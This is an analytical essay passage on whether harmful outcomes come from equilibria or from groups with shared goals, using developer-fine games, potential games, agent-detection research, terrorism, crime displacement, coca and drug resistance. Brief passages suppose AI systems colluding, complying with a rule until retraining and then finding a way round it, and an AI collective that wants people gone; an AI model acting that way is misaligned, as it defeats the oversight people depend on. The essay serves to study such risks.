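The difference is clearer when enforcement is more limited. Suppose the regulator can tell exactly who was hasty but can prosecute only one developer a round. If it chose among five hasty developers at random, each would face a fine of 5 with probability 0.2. The average fine would be 1, which is too little to deter haste.

The regulator can do better by publishing an ordered list of the developers and promising to fine the first hasty one on it. The developer at the top knows that haste would gain it 2 but certainly bring a fine of 5, so it is careful. The second developer can work this out and knows that it would be fined if it were hasty, so it is careful too. The same reasoning applies to the third, fourth and fifth. All five are careful, even though the regulator can prosecute only one.

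A collective can defeat this rule for 5 a round. The developer at the top of the list is hasty and takes the fine, the others contribute 1 each towards it, and the regulator has no capacity left to prosecute them. No separate competitor would volunteer to be fined. A single reckless developer at the top would protect the others by accident, but the regulator could stop this by moving it to the bottom. Reordering the list doesn't work against the collective, because whoever is at the top can take the fine for the rest.

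So the second premise needs to be narrower. Participants in an equilibrium make counter-moves that benefit them individually, often including hiding. A collective goal adds counter-moves that are worthwhile only for the group as a whole, such as funding a repeal or sacrificing one member to protect the others. Rules that work by setting competitors against one another are especially vulnerable to these joint counter-moves.

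However, the extra moves depend on the group's ability to keep its members committed. If the developer at the top of the list doubts that the others will share the fine, it goes back to being careful. A regulator can encourage such doubts, for instance by offering immunity to the first member who reveals the arrangement. An equilibrium among separate competitors lacks this weakness because they have no arrangement to betray. AI systems that could verify one another's commitments might be less vulnerable to it than human conspirators are.

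### Who bears the harm

In the original game, developers like the rule because haste damages a market they share. Many harmful equilibria don't hurt their participants in this way. Suppose instead that each hasty choice does 5 in damage, all of it to people outside the industry. A developer still gains 3 by choosing haste, but now loses nothing when others choose it.

The old fines no longer deter anyone, because a developer now gains 3 instead of 2 by choosing haste over care. Deterring open haste takes a fine above 6, and deterring hidden haste takes one above 25. With a fine of 30, all five developers are careful and each gets 0. If the rule is repealed, each gets 3. Repeal is therefore worth 3 to each developer and 15 to the five together, and it still costs 12.

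No single developer would pay 12 to gain 3, but the five have a reason to organise. If they split the bill equally, each pays 2.4 and keeps 0.6. If one refuses, the other four have to pay 3 each and only break even, so they have little reason to go ahead without the fifth. A deal in which each pays only if the rest do therefore gives every developer a reason to join.

The economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) is the classic account of this problem. People who would all gain from something may fail to get it, because each benefits whether or not they contribute. Small groups tend to do better than large ones, and groups that can reward contributors or punish the rest do better than groups that can't. With twenty developers, repeal would be worth 60 in total for the same cost of 12. But each developer could more easily leave the cost to the others, who would still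 gain by paying it.

Olson also discussed groups in which one member gains enough to pay the whole cost. Suppose one large developer would earn 13 a round from repeal and four small ones would earn 0.5 each, so the total is still 15. The large developer pays for repeal by itself and keeps 1, while the others benefit without paying. The countermeasure fails at the political stage without any collective, because repeal is profitable for one participant acting alone.

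The outsiders lose 25 a round when the rule is removed, which is more than the developers gain, so in principle they could outbid the industry. But if the loss is spread over a million people, each loses 0.000025, and few would write a letter to prevent that. On Olson's account, a small industry can therefore defeat a large public even when the public has more at stake.

Between these extremes, the developers bear a share *s* of the damage and outsiders bear the rest. When everyone is hasty, each developer gets 3 − 5*s*. This is negative if the developers bear more than 60% of the damage, in which case they welcome an effective rule. If they bear less, they would prefer to have no rule, but repeal is worth more than 12 to the five together only if they bear less than 12%. Between 12% and 60%, they dislike the rule but put up with it.

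The 60% and 12% come from the invented payoffs, and it's hard to say where AI companies would fall. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives some reasons to think that AI companies bear much of the harm from unsafe products. For example, crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly, and cancelled orders cost tens of billions more. Carlsmith also notes that a severe enough failure could kill the decision-makers and their families, a risk that similarly gives anyone working on a doomsday virus a strong incentive not to release it.

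Extinction would be an extreme case of both patterns. Nearly everyone it killed would be an outsider, but the developers would die too, and their own lives might matter more to them than any profit. Developers who believed in the danger could then support a rule that bound all of them. Those who thought the danger was remote would treat it as somebody else's problem and might organise against the rule.

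If they did organise, the distinction between an equilibrium and a collective goal would be less clear. An industry association that plans to remove the rule and restore haste represents that outcome and works for it, although none of its members cares about haste for its own sake. The countermeasure has given separate competitors a new joint interest. In this example, the association would still be easier to stop than a collective committed to haste, because it gives up once repeal costs more than 15 a round, while the committed collective carries on up to 20.

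### Defending against chance and against a planner

The difference also affects where people should put their defences. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) studies a defender who must divide a limited resource among several sites. In one version of the problem, chance decides which site suffers, and in the other an adversary does. The models are linear. In the version used in *A two-resource allocation algorithm with an application to large-scale zero-sum defensive games* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum), each unit of defence at a site reduces the expected damage from an attack there by the same amount until the site is fully protected.

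A defender facing chance should concentrate resources on the sites where they do the most good, while one facing an adversary should spread them to reduce the damage at whichever site is most vulnerable. Golany and colleagues find that neither policy matches the common practice of allocating resources proportionally.

An invented case with three sites illustrates the reasons. Without defences, a disaster would do damage of 100 at the port, 80 at the power station or 60 at the warehouse. Each unit of defence prevents 10 of this damage, and the defender has 6 units. Exactly one disaster will happen. If its location is random, the probabilities are 0.2 for the port, 0.2 for the power station and 0.6 for the warehouse.

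If chance determines which site is hit, each unit at the warehouse reduces expected damage by 6 (0.6 × 10), and each unit anywhere else reduces it by 2. The defender should therefore put all 6 units at the warehouse, which makes it completely safe and cuts expected damage from 72 to 36. But a planner who can see the defences will attack the port and do damage of 100, the same as if the defender had done nothing.

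The defender's best policy against the planner is to put 4 units at the port and 2 at the power station. An attack on any of the three sites then does 60 damage, so the planner has no better target. Dividing the units in proportion to the damage each site would suffer undefended does worse than the best policy in both cases.

| Units at port, power station, warehouse | Expected damage if chance chooses | Damage if a planner chooses |
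|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 6 (concentrated) | 36 | 100 |
| 4, 2, 0 (spread) | 60 | 60 |
| 2.5, 2, 1.5 (proportional) | 54 | 75 |

Mistaking a planner for chance adds 40 to the defender's loss here, and the opposite mistake adds 24. A defender who must either concentrate or spread the defences should therefore spread them unless the probability that chance is at work exceeds 62.5%.

*Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) does a similar calculation for 47 American urban areas and a budget of $675 million, the federal grant total for 2004. The attacker may be strategic, in which case it sees the defences and strikes where the expected loss is greatest, or it may choose targets according to fixed probabilities. In the model, each extra dollar spent on a city protects it less than the one before.

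In one example, the attacker who ignores the defences is equally likely to strike New York and Chicago. If the government is sure it faces this attacker, it should spend about $400 million on New York and $273 million on Chicago. San Francisco gets nothing, so a strategic attacker could strike there and cause an expected property loss of $57 million. If the attacker is strategic with probability 0.8, the government should defend six cities, though the sixth, Philadelphia, receives only about half a million dollars. An attack on any city would then cause an expected loss of no more than $21 million.

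Shan and Zhuang also compare the losses from misjudging whether an attacker is strategic. In their main cases, planning for a strategic attacker is the safer choice whenever the probability of a non-strategic one is below 73%, and in some cases the threshold is higher. When they vary the budget, the threshold stays above 58%, though they acknowledge that it can fall below 50% in extreme cases. For someone who can't tell whether a group of AI systems has a goal, this is a reason to lean towards assuming that it does.

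But the models fit a harmful equilibrium badly, because competitors don't behave like chance events. They also move when a regulator blocks one route. The attacker in Shan and Zhuang's model seeks the site where it can do the most damage, whereas a competing company seeks the most profit. If a regulator inspects medical AI closely and financial AI hardly at all, hasty companies may move into finance, whether or not mistakes there do the most harm. A regulator who knows the payoffs can predict this and concentrate inspectors where haste would be most profitable. If a collective wants to harm people, the regulator has to worry about the target where an attack would do the most harm, even when nobody could profit from attacking it. A collective that only wants haste falls between these two cases, because it would attack the rule but not the port.

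Both models also leave out some of what defenders can do. Shan and Zhuang assume that the government neither hides its defences nor deters attacks. GIT Sicherheit's *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis*, a trade report on a special issue of the journal *Risk Analysis*, points out that terrorists, unlike hurricanes, can be informed, deceived, deterred or distracted. Defenders can therefore try to influence the decisions of a group that plans.

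People could sometimes pay the collective to leave the rule alone. The collective that spends 12 on repeal ends up 8 ahead, so it would do better to accept any payment above 8 a round. Without a rule, paying the original five competitors to be careful would take more than 2 each, or over 10 in total. By that measure, the collective is cheaper to redirect than the equilibrium. But the bargain works only if the collective wants something people can give it and keeps its side afterwards. A collective of AI systems that wanted people gone might meet neither condition.

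## Equilibria that behave as if they had a goal

The examples so far specified which groups had a goal. With real groups we have to work that out, and there is a mathematical reason to doubt that the distinction means much. In many games, people who each pursue their own interests behave as a group exactly as if they were maximising something together. If a harmful equilibrium can look like a collective goal in this way, the two may be only different descriptions of the same behaviour.

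### Two roads

In an example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, drivers can reach a city by two roads. The ring road always takes an hour. The bridge takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers uses it. The bridge is quicker unless everyone uses it, so drivers on the ring road gain by switching. They all end up on the bridge and take an hour. If they split evenly, half would still take an hour, the other half would take 30 minutes, and the average would be 45 minutes.

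The drivers act as if they were minimising *P* = *x*²/2 + 1 − *x*. This is similar to the average journey time, *x*² + 1 − *x* hours, which they don't minimise. The slope of *P* is *x* − 1, the difference between the two journey times, so *P* falls whenever drivers save time by switching and is lowest when everyone is on the bridge. The last column of the table shows how *P* changes under a bridge toll worth half an hour to each driver.

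| Share on the bridge | Average journey (hours) | *P* without a toll | *P* with a toll of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

If the police close the bridge for a morning, *P* rises to 1, and the drivers bring it back down to 0.5 after the bridge reopens. An observer could predict this return by supposing that the traffic wants the bridge full. An *as-if goal* is a quantity that a group's behaviour tends to maximise although nothing in the group represents it. In this example, the quantity is −*P*.

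Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley gave the general definition in *Potential Games* (1996). A game has a potential if a single function changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. A player who raises its own payoff this way therefore also raises the potential. Sandholm extended the idea to very large populations in *Potential Games with Continuous Player Sets* (1997). He showed that the potential rises as long as options with higher payoffs tend to gain users. If people also never stop switching while a better option remains, they reach an equilibrium from any starting point.

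The five-developer game also has a potential. A developer gains 2 by switching to haste whatever the others do, so the potential is twice the number of hasty developers. The five developers' total payoff is the negative of this potential, so they behave as if they had agreed to minimize it.

As-if goals are easy to find. Sandholm points out that every game in which a single large population chooses between two options has a potential. With more options, a game has a potential only if it meets a condition that he considers rather strong. Adding users to one option must change the payoff to users of a second option exactly as much as adding users to the second changes the payoff to users of the first.

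Some contests have no potential. Suppose a smuggler chooses between two ports and an inspector chooses which one to watch. The smuggler moves to the unwatched port, the inspector follows, and after each has moved twice they are back where they started. A potential would have to rise with each of the four moves and still end at its original value, which is impossible.

### What a toll does to the as-if goal

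With the toll of 0.5, the bridge costs a driver *x* + 0.5 and the ring road still costs 1, so the two are equal when half the drivers use the bridge. The toll adds *x*/2 to *P*, which moves the lowest point of *P* to this even split. Drivers still take whichever road costs less. That habit used to fill the bridge, but after a disturbance it now restores the even split rather than the old flow.

A planner can go further and charge each bridge user for the total delay they cause the others, which is *x* hours. *P* then becomes *x*² + 1 − *x*, the average journey time, so the drivers act as if they shared the planner's aim. Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2005) note in *How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* that charging drivers for the congestion they cause is a well-known way to remove the inefficiency of selfish route choices. In *Evolutionary Implementation and Congestion Pricing*, Sandholm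 designs road prices under which drivers who adjust in any reasonable short-sighted way come to behave as the planner wants.

A toll that rises with traffic also works better when the planner makes a mistake. Suppose the ring road turns out to take 0.8 hours. The fixed toll then leaves 30% of drivers on the bridge, when 40% would give the shortest average journey. The toll of *x* leads 40% to take the bridge without anyone recalculating the toll.

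However, the drivers gain nothing from the toll alone. When traffic splits evenly, the ring road takes an hour, and the bridge takes half an hour plus a toll worth another half hour. Drivers benefit only if the planner returns the revenue, worth 0.25 hours per driver on average, or spends it on something they value. Otherwise they have no reason to defend the toll, though they also have nothing lasting to gain by abolishing it.

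If developers are certain to be fined *F* for haste, the potential changes from 2 times the number of hasty companies to (2 − *F*) times that number. A fine of 3 makes the multiplier negative, so the group behaves as if it wanted care instead of haste.

Now suppose that all the drivers belong to a club that wants the bridge full. The toll makes a full bridge more expensive, but it doesn't make the members want an even split. They might pay the toll out of club funds or campaign against it. This suggests a way to defend the distinction, because policy can change an as-if goal by changing the payoffs it depends on, while a goal that the group represents stays the same.

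### Finding an agent by changing its world

Applying the suggestion requires a way to find out what a group is pursuing. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes one for agents in general. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe wouldn't adapt if somebody widened the pipe. But a company that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

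The system has to be able to learn about the change. In one of their examples, a mouse starts between two squares on an icy floor. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, and one time in four the mouse slips to the side it didn't choose, so going right finds the cheese 70% of the time. If the mouse instead slipped three times in four, and had learned this from earlier trials, it would go left. A mouse that met the new ice for the first time would still go right, even if it was aiming for the cheese.

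Kenton and colleagues also give a procedure for separating what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. To test whether the mouse cares about standing on the right or only about the cheese, an experimenter can make the cheese appear independently of where the mouse stands. A mouse that wants only cheese then has no reason to respond to changes in the ice. For the five developers, the corresponding experiment is the rule that removes the advantage of rushing.

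Under the definition alone, though, traffic looks like an agent. If engineers cut the travel time on the ring road to 0.8 hours without a toll, the share of drivers on the bridge would fall from 100% to 80%. Much like the mouse, the traffic as a whole adapts when the results of its choices change. So the definition rules out rocks, but it doesn't distinguish equilibria from collective goals.

### When a country behaves like one agent

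Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as a collective agent when a simpler model that replaces its members with a single rational agent correctly predicts how the group responds to interventions. They separate out trivial cases, because anything can be described as an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes, and this description avoids false predictions without making useful ones.

One of their cases is a standard two-part design in machine learning. An "actor" chooses whichever action a "critic" rates highest, and the critic adjusts its ratings to match the rewards that actions bring. Neither part maximises reward, yet if somebody changes which action earns the reward, the critic's ratings change and so does the actor's choice. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the pair can be accurately modelled as a single agent maximising reward.

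They also run a simulation with 1,000 citizens in five countries. Each citizen benefits from pollution at home up to a point and suffers from the world total. Each country sets its pollution by a vote, and the vote follows one of three rules:

- Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, and payments between them make honesty the best policy. The country then chooses the level that maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities.
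- Under median voting, the country adopts the middle one of its citizens' preferred levels.
- Under a random dictator, a lottery picks one citizen, whose preferences decide.

The intervention reduced how much individual citizens valued pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. The researchers then modelled each country as one agent. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in countries' preferences, and tested the predictions on 500 more. The baseline prediction was that pollution would stay at its level before the intervention, or at its average for the random dictator.

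| Voting rule | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The result for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting is unsurprising, because the sum of the citizens' utilities has the same form as one citizen's utility. The one-agent model is therefore exactly right, and the remaining error comes from the network's imperfect translation. Nothing guarantees that the model fits median voting, so the 88.6% is more informative. The model fails under a random dictator because the country's aims change from one draw to the next, even though the country follows one person's aims very closely after each draw.

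The simulation also gives the one-agent model a lot of freedom. A country pollutes *q* = *α*/2 − *δQ*, where *Q* is the world total, *δ* measures how strongly the country responds to that total, and *α* measures its own taste for pollution. The network can set a new *α* for every country after every intervention, and setting *α* = 2(*q* + *δQ*) for each country reproduces any five pollution levels. Any voting rule with predictable results could therefore pass, given enough training data. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept, and it shows how to turn "this country acts like one agent" into a prediction that can be wrong, but a good score may mean only that the country's behaviour is predictable.

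The freedom matters for policy because the intervention changes the countries' goals. A country that pollutes less after the tax, exactly as the model predicts, hasn't resisted it. Such a country can score well as a collective agent and still be as easy to redirect as the drivers were.

### Holding the goal fixed

A stricter test would infer the group's goal from its behaviour before a countermeasure, then use the same goal to predict its behaviour afterwards. If the drivers' goal were to minimise the original *P*, the bridge would be full after the toll, but half of them leave, so that goal no longer predicts what they do. The club's desire to keep the bridge full correctly predicts that members will subsidise the toll or fight it.

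One could fairly say that the drivers' goal never changed. Each wanted to minimize time and tolls combined, and the toll changed the world instead of the goal. Whether a goal "survives" therefore depends on what the observer includes in it. Specifying the goal as the harmful outcome itself avoids this problem. A policy-maker wants to know whether the group will fill the bridge again, and the drivers and the club still differ in that respect.

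This narrows the claim about represented goals. Suppose the five developers merge into one company whose board represents profit as its goal and plans for it. In the original game, the merged company would choose care without any fine, because it would bear all the damage that the separate companies did to one another. If the damage falls on outsiders instead, the company chooses haste unless it is certain to be fined more than 3 for each hasty product line. Like the industry association, it would pay for repeal only while repeal was profitable. The fine prevents the harmful outcome without changing the board's goal, because haste was only a means to profit.

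A represented goal may survive a change in payoffs, but people can still end it by replacing a leader, persuading members or retraining an AI system. Conversely, an as-if goal lasts as long as nobody can change the payoffs that produce it.

Whether a group acts like an agent also depends on who is counted as part of it. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat attached to a heater that starts cooling the room. The thermostat keeps doing what it did before, so by itself it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. Someone can also design the payoffs in an equilibrium. Suppose the owner of shops on the bridge pays drivers to use it. The drivers have no shared aim, but when the toll moves half of them to the ring road, the shop owner may increase the payments to bring them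 back. Before treating a harmful outcome as a mere equilibrium, people should therefore check whether somebody who wants that outcome is setting the payoffs.

### What a representation adds

*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) builds on the causal definition with a more demanding one, which it calls functional agency. A system must choose actions that serve an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. A thermostat does only the first. The paper treats agency as a matter of degree, and the most sophisticated kind of outcome model it describes can represent what would have happened under a different choice.

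Each driver has this kind of model for their own journey. Traffic adapts without anyone having a model of the whole flow, but a group needs one to plan joint actions, such as having one member accept a fine on behalf of the others.

In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents each choose 0 or 1 and always receive the same payoff: 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. They share a goal completely, but if each makes the best reply to the other, they can get stuck at 0, because either would lose by switching alone. A single agent making both choices would pick 1 each time, so the pair doesn't count as a single agent. If each instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both choose 1 and the pair does count as one.

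Suppose the outcome with the higher payoff, where both agents choose 1, harms outsiders, and a court orders both to choose 0 for one round. When the order lapses, agents that only make best replies stay at 0, because each still expects the other to choose it. A pair that can compare the two outcomes and move together returns to 1. An investigator could use the one-round order to distinguish these two cases, but has to choose a disturbance that suits the game, since the same order couldn't distinguish them for the five developers, each of whom gained by returning to haste alone.

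In principle, then, a purely behavioural test could be enough. If a representation makes any difference to policy, it changes how the group responds to some countermeasure, and somebody could observe that response. But the most informative countermeasure may be one that nobody has tried. For example, before any toll exists, a regulator could discover that the club has set money aside to pay one, which watching the bridge would not have revealed.

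Timing is also a problem. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that their models describe where behaviour settles, not how it gets there, so a regulator with a correct model might still not know whether the harm will return in a week or a decade. Kenton and colleagues point out that a system trained by trial and error generally stops adapting once its developers freeze it, and they place the agency in the training process instead. With AI systems, an observer might therefore stop watching too soon, because a group of frozen systems could comply with a new rule for months and then find a way round it after the next round of training.

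But a representation of a goal can also mislead investigators. A club may have a plan that its members ignore, and a group of AI agents may exchange messages about a goal without the messages affecting what they do. Investigators can test whether the plan guides anyone by changing it. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest using their framework this way on groups of language models, for instance to detect collusion between AI debaters whose rivalry is supposed to keep them honest. If changing the supposed goal doesn't change anyone's behaviour, the plan gives a regulator little reason to expect organised resistance.

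## How organised groups, markets and microbes have responded to countermeasures

Regulators can rarely experiment on a group to find out what it wants, but governments and doctors have long interfered with harmful patterns of behaviour, and researchers have measured some of the results. If only collectives that represent outcomes adapt, terrorist organisations should find ways round countermeasures, while burglars who work alone, farmers who sell into a market, and bacteria should not.

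### Hijackers and metal detectors

Between 1968 and 1972, according to Scientific American, hijackers seized or tried to seize 326 flights worldwide, 137 of which had taken off in the United States. In December 1972, the US aviation regulator issued emergency rules that required passengers and their hand luggage to be screened with metal detectors and X-ray machines.

In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) used quarterly data on international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988, and a statistical model that allowed for links between different kinds of attack, to test whether a policy against one kind affected the others. Metal detectors reduced hijackings, but kidnappings and assassinations increased, as did "barricade missions", in which attackers occupy a building and hold hostages. Fortifying embassies led to fewer barricade missions in the long run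 and more assassinations.

CrimeSolutions, a US government website that rates crime policies, reports pooled estimates from a review of five studies. Tighter airport security was associated with about 6 fewer hijackings per period and about 7 more attacks of other kinds. The combined effect on all attacks was not statistically significant. Taken at face value, these estimates suggest that terrorists replaced hijackings with at least as many other attacks.

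Those numbers need some caution because four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they are not independent confirmations. Counting attacks also gives an assassination the same weight as the seizure of a full airliner. NSF, the US science funding agency, reports Sandler's conclusion that when terrorists turned from facilities to people, there may have been fewer incidents but the human toll was greater. Public Safety Canada's summary of counter-terrorism research found almost no high-quality evaluations. *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) looked at groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived. It found that some other kinds of attack increased, but the detectors also reduced attacks they weren't meant to stop.

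Substitution suggests that the attackers wanted something they could get through more than one kind of attack. Dozens of the hijackers in 1968 and 1969 diverted planes to Cuba, and someone who only wants to get to Cuba has no use for an assassination. An organisation that wants publicity or political concessions can switch to another method when one is blocked.

However, the totals can't show that any particular organisation switched, since one group might have given up hijacking while an unrelated group took up kidnapping. Enders explains substitution without appealing to anything special about shared goals. In University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, he compares terrorist groups to business firms that economise on scarce resources. If one type of attack starts to require more resources, they move to similar types that now require less. The resources a burglar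 needs for different methods can change in the same way.

The effect of organisation is clearer when groups work together. Sandler (2003), in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism*, describes terrorist networks that pool money, intelligence, training and sometimes people. They look for the country with the weakest defences and send their best team there. Governments cooperate less well, partly because they think only as far as the next election, and each may spend heavily on defences that divert attacks to other countries. No international terrorist attack took place on American soil in 1998 or 2000, but terrorists attacked American interests elsewhere 111 times in 1998 and 200 times in 2000.

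An organisation can impose a joint cost on a member who doesn't share its goal, even in a suicide attack. Suicide attacks look like the clearest case of a member making a sacrifice for the group, as the developer who volunteered to take the fine did, but Sandler lists private reasons that might be enough, such as an expected reward in heaven or payments to the bomber's family. Some bombers act under threats, and others don't know what they have agreed to. There is some evidence that nobody told the two men who drove a truck bomb into the US Marine barracks in Beirut in 1983 that they would die.

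### Offenders who act alone

Most burglars and shoplifters have no plan for the total amount of crime in a city. If the premise were right, blocking their opportunities should simply reduce crime.

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes particular crimes harder or less rewarding, for example by closing a street or tightening security at cash machines. In 102 of the evaluations, researchers had checked, about 570 times in all, whether crime moved elsewhere or changed form (displacement) or also fell among targets that the measure didn't cover (diffusion of benefits). The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the results.

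| What might change | Number of checks | Crime displaced | Benefits spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The 26% is a share of checks, not the share of prevented crimes that reappeared. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether the evidence in each check was "consistent with" displacement, so the percentages are only a general guide. In the 13 studies that allowed a fuller calculation, less crime moved to other places, on average, than was prevented. Some displacement may have been missed, because offenders can move to another police district or switch to online fraud, which is harder to detect.

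Some offenders stop when a crime becomes harder. If a local supermarket improves its security, a casual shoplifter is unlikely to travel to a distant one. When police closed streets and patrolled a prostitution market in London, researchers found little sign that the women had moved elsewhere. Many had sold sex because it was an easy way to make money, and gave up when it stopped being easy. Career criminals and people with an addiction are more likely to look for another opportunity, particularly one near a place they know.

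Offenders acting separately can thoroughly defeat a countermeasure when other opportunities are close by. *Pushing Crime Around the Corner?* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with the city of Bogotá that randomly assigned 1,919 high-crime streets to eight months of doubled policing, better municipal services, both or neither. Security improved on the targeted streets, but the effects on other streets outweighed the improvement. Intensive policing appeared to push property crime onto nearby streets, while its effect on violent crime was unclear. This fits the idea that people who steal for money will look for it elsewhere, whereas someone who starts a fight in anger may not look for another.

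Drivers don't need a collective goal to avoid police checkpoints. EGAP's *Hot Spots & Place-Based Policing* describes research on a crackdown on drunk driving in India, in which the researchers attributed one of their findings to drivers learning where the checkpoints were.

Offenders who act separately therefore adapt, though less completely than terrorists did, judging by the hijacking figures. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a collective goal, because terrorists are also more determined than the average shoplifter. A lone offender with the same determination might be just as hard to stop.

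### Coca growers

The cocaine trade combines the separate choices of farmers, who grow coca, the plant from which cocaine is made, with the organised choices of traffickers, who buy it. Nearly all coca comes from Colombia, Peru and Bolivia (Valencia, 2025, *Coca Cultivation in Selected Andean Countries*). In the 1990s, coca growing fell in Peru and Bolivia while their governments were fighting the trade, and rose in Colombia. People often call this the balloon effect, because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another.

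The price of coca could produce such a shift by itself. Suppose two countries grow coca, using invented numbers. At a price of *P*, farmers in each country plant *P* thousand hectares, and traffickers want to buy the crop from a total of 300 − *P* thousand hectares. The price settles at 100, and farmers plant 100 thousand hectares in each country.

Now one government destroys half of its country's crop. Farmers there expect to sell only half of what they grow, so they plant *P*/2 thousand hectares and sell the crop from *P*/4 thousand. The price rises to 133. Farmers in the other country plant 133 thousand hectares, and traffickers get the crop from 167 thousand hectares instead of 200 thousand. The other country has made up half of the first country's lost sales. If the traffickers had bought the crop from 200 thousand hectares whatever the price, the price would have risen to 160 and the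 other country would have made up all of the lost sales. Its farmers can respond this way knowing only the price of coca, even if they have never heard of the eradication programme.

The latest figures are consistent with some movement of this kind but can't establish it. LatinNews' *Peru bucks Andean trend of rising coca cultivation* (2026) reports that between 2023 and 2024 coca growing reached a new high in Colombia and rose fastest in Bolivia, while it fell in Peru for the third year running. Eradication may not have caused either the fall or the rises.

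Displacement also can't explain most of the long-term increase. Global coca cultivation reached a record 385,100 hectares in 2024, almost three times as much as a decade earlier, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Illicit crop cultivation*. If farmers had only been replacing fields lost in other countries, the total would have stayed roughly level. Colombia alone had 204,000 hectares in 2021, up 43% from the year before, Reuters reported in *Colombia's potential cocaine production at record high, U.N. says* (2022).

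Planning by traffickers may be part of the explanation. Latin Times quotes a description of armed and criminal groups that create demand in new markets rather than wait for it. A trafficking organisation that opens a new market and arranges the supply for it is pursuing a goal, whereas a farmer who responds to a higher price is adapting separately. Coca fields look the same in satellite pictures in either case, so the coca figures are weak evidence for both sides of the argument about collective goals.

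Opium is a useful comparison because one measure, Afghanistan's ban, had such a large effect. UNODC estimates that opium poppy covered 113,800 hectares worldwide in 2025, 63% less than in 2022, the last year before the ban was enforced. That is a fall of nearly 200,000 hectares. Myanmar and Mexico also grow the crop, but three years after the ban, farmers outside Afghanistan had not come close to replacing what was lost, although many people in the market had a reason to replace it. They may still do so, and stored opium may have limited the rise in prices.

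### Bacteria, drugs and vaccines

Bacteria and viruses adapt without planning, much as Ofria's simulated organisms did. Six years after doctors began using penicillin, most samples of *Staphylococcus aureus* in British hospitals were resistant to it. Yet most human vaccines have kept working for decades, and smallpox vaccination eradicated the disease before any strain evolved that could spread between vaccinated people. Kennedy and Read (2017) examine the reasons for this difference in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?*

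Timing is part of their answer. Doctors usually give drugs after symptoms appear, when the pathogen population in the patient may already be enormous and varied. A vaccine prepares the immune system in advance, so the pathogen population usually stays small. In rodents, tuberculosis vaccination reduced the peak number of bacteria by a factor of 100 to 100,000.

The other part is that vaccines usually have more targets than drugs. A drug often interferes with a single step in a pathogen's chemistry, so a single mutation may be enough to resist it. A vaccine usually leads the body to attack many parts of the pathogen at once. After a tetanus booster, for example, a healthy person can have about 100 different antibodies against the toxin. The set differs from person to person, so a strain that escaped one person's antibodies might not escape another's.

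To illustrate how strongly the two features work together, suppose that one pathogen in 100 million has a mutation that defeats an attack on one target, and that mutations against different targets arise independently.

| Size of the population when treatment acts | Expected number resistant, one target | Expected number resistant, two targets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 100 | 0.000001 |
| 1 million | 0.01 | 0.0000000001 |

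When treatment starts late and has only one target, about 100 pathogens resistant to it are already present. Either adding a second target or starting early makes it unlikely that even one resistant pathogen is present.

Acting early also keeps partial resistance from helping a pathogen spread. When treatment starts late, a slightly resistant strain survives a little longer than other strains while the patient is still infectious, so it reaches more people, and later mutations can make it more resistant. If a vaccine keeps the number of pathogens in a person too small to infect anyone else, slight resistance doesn't help the strain spread, and it would need a large increase in resistance all at once.

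Results with the HIV drug zidovudine support the explanation about timing. When doctors gave it alone to people who already had HIV, the virus routinely developed resistance. When they gave it to healthcare workers straight after exposure, it cut the risk of infection fivefold.

The vaccines that evolution has made less effective tend to lack at least one of the two protections. Vaccines against Marek's disease in chickens prevented illness but still let the virus multiply and spread, and the virus evolved resistance to two generations of them. The hepatitis B vaccine's protection depends almost entirely on one small region of the virus, and any of several single mutations can let the virus escape it. In both cases the vaccines still did a lot of good after resistance appeared.

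Pneumococcal vaccines cover only some strains of the bacterium, and other strains became more common after vaccination began. The vaccines still worked against most of the strains they targeted. This replacement of some strains by others is closer to the case of the hasty newcomer that replaces a bankrupt company. Kennedy and Read treat it as a separate process and don't claim that early action or more targets would prevent it.

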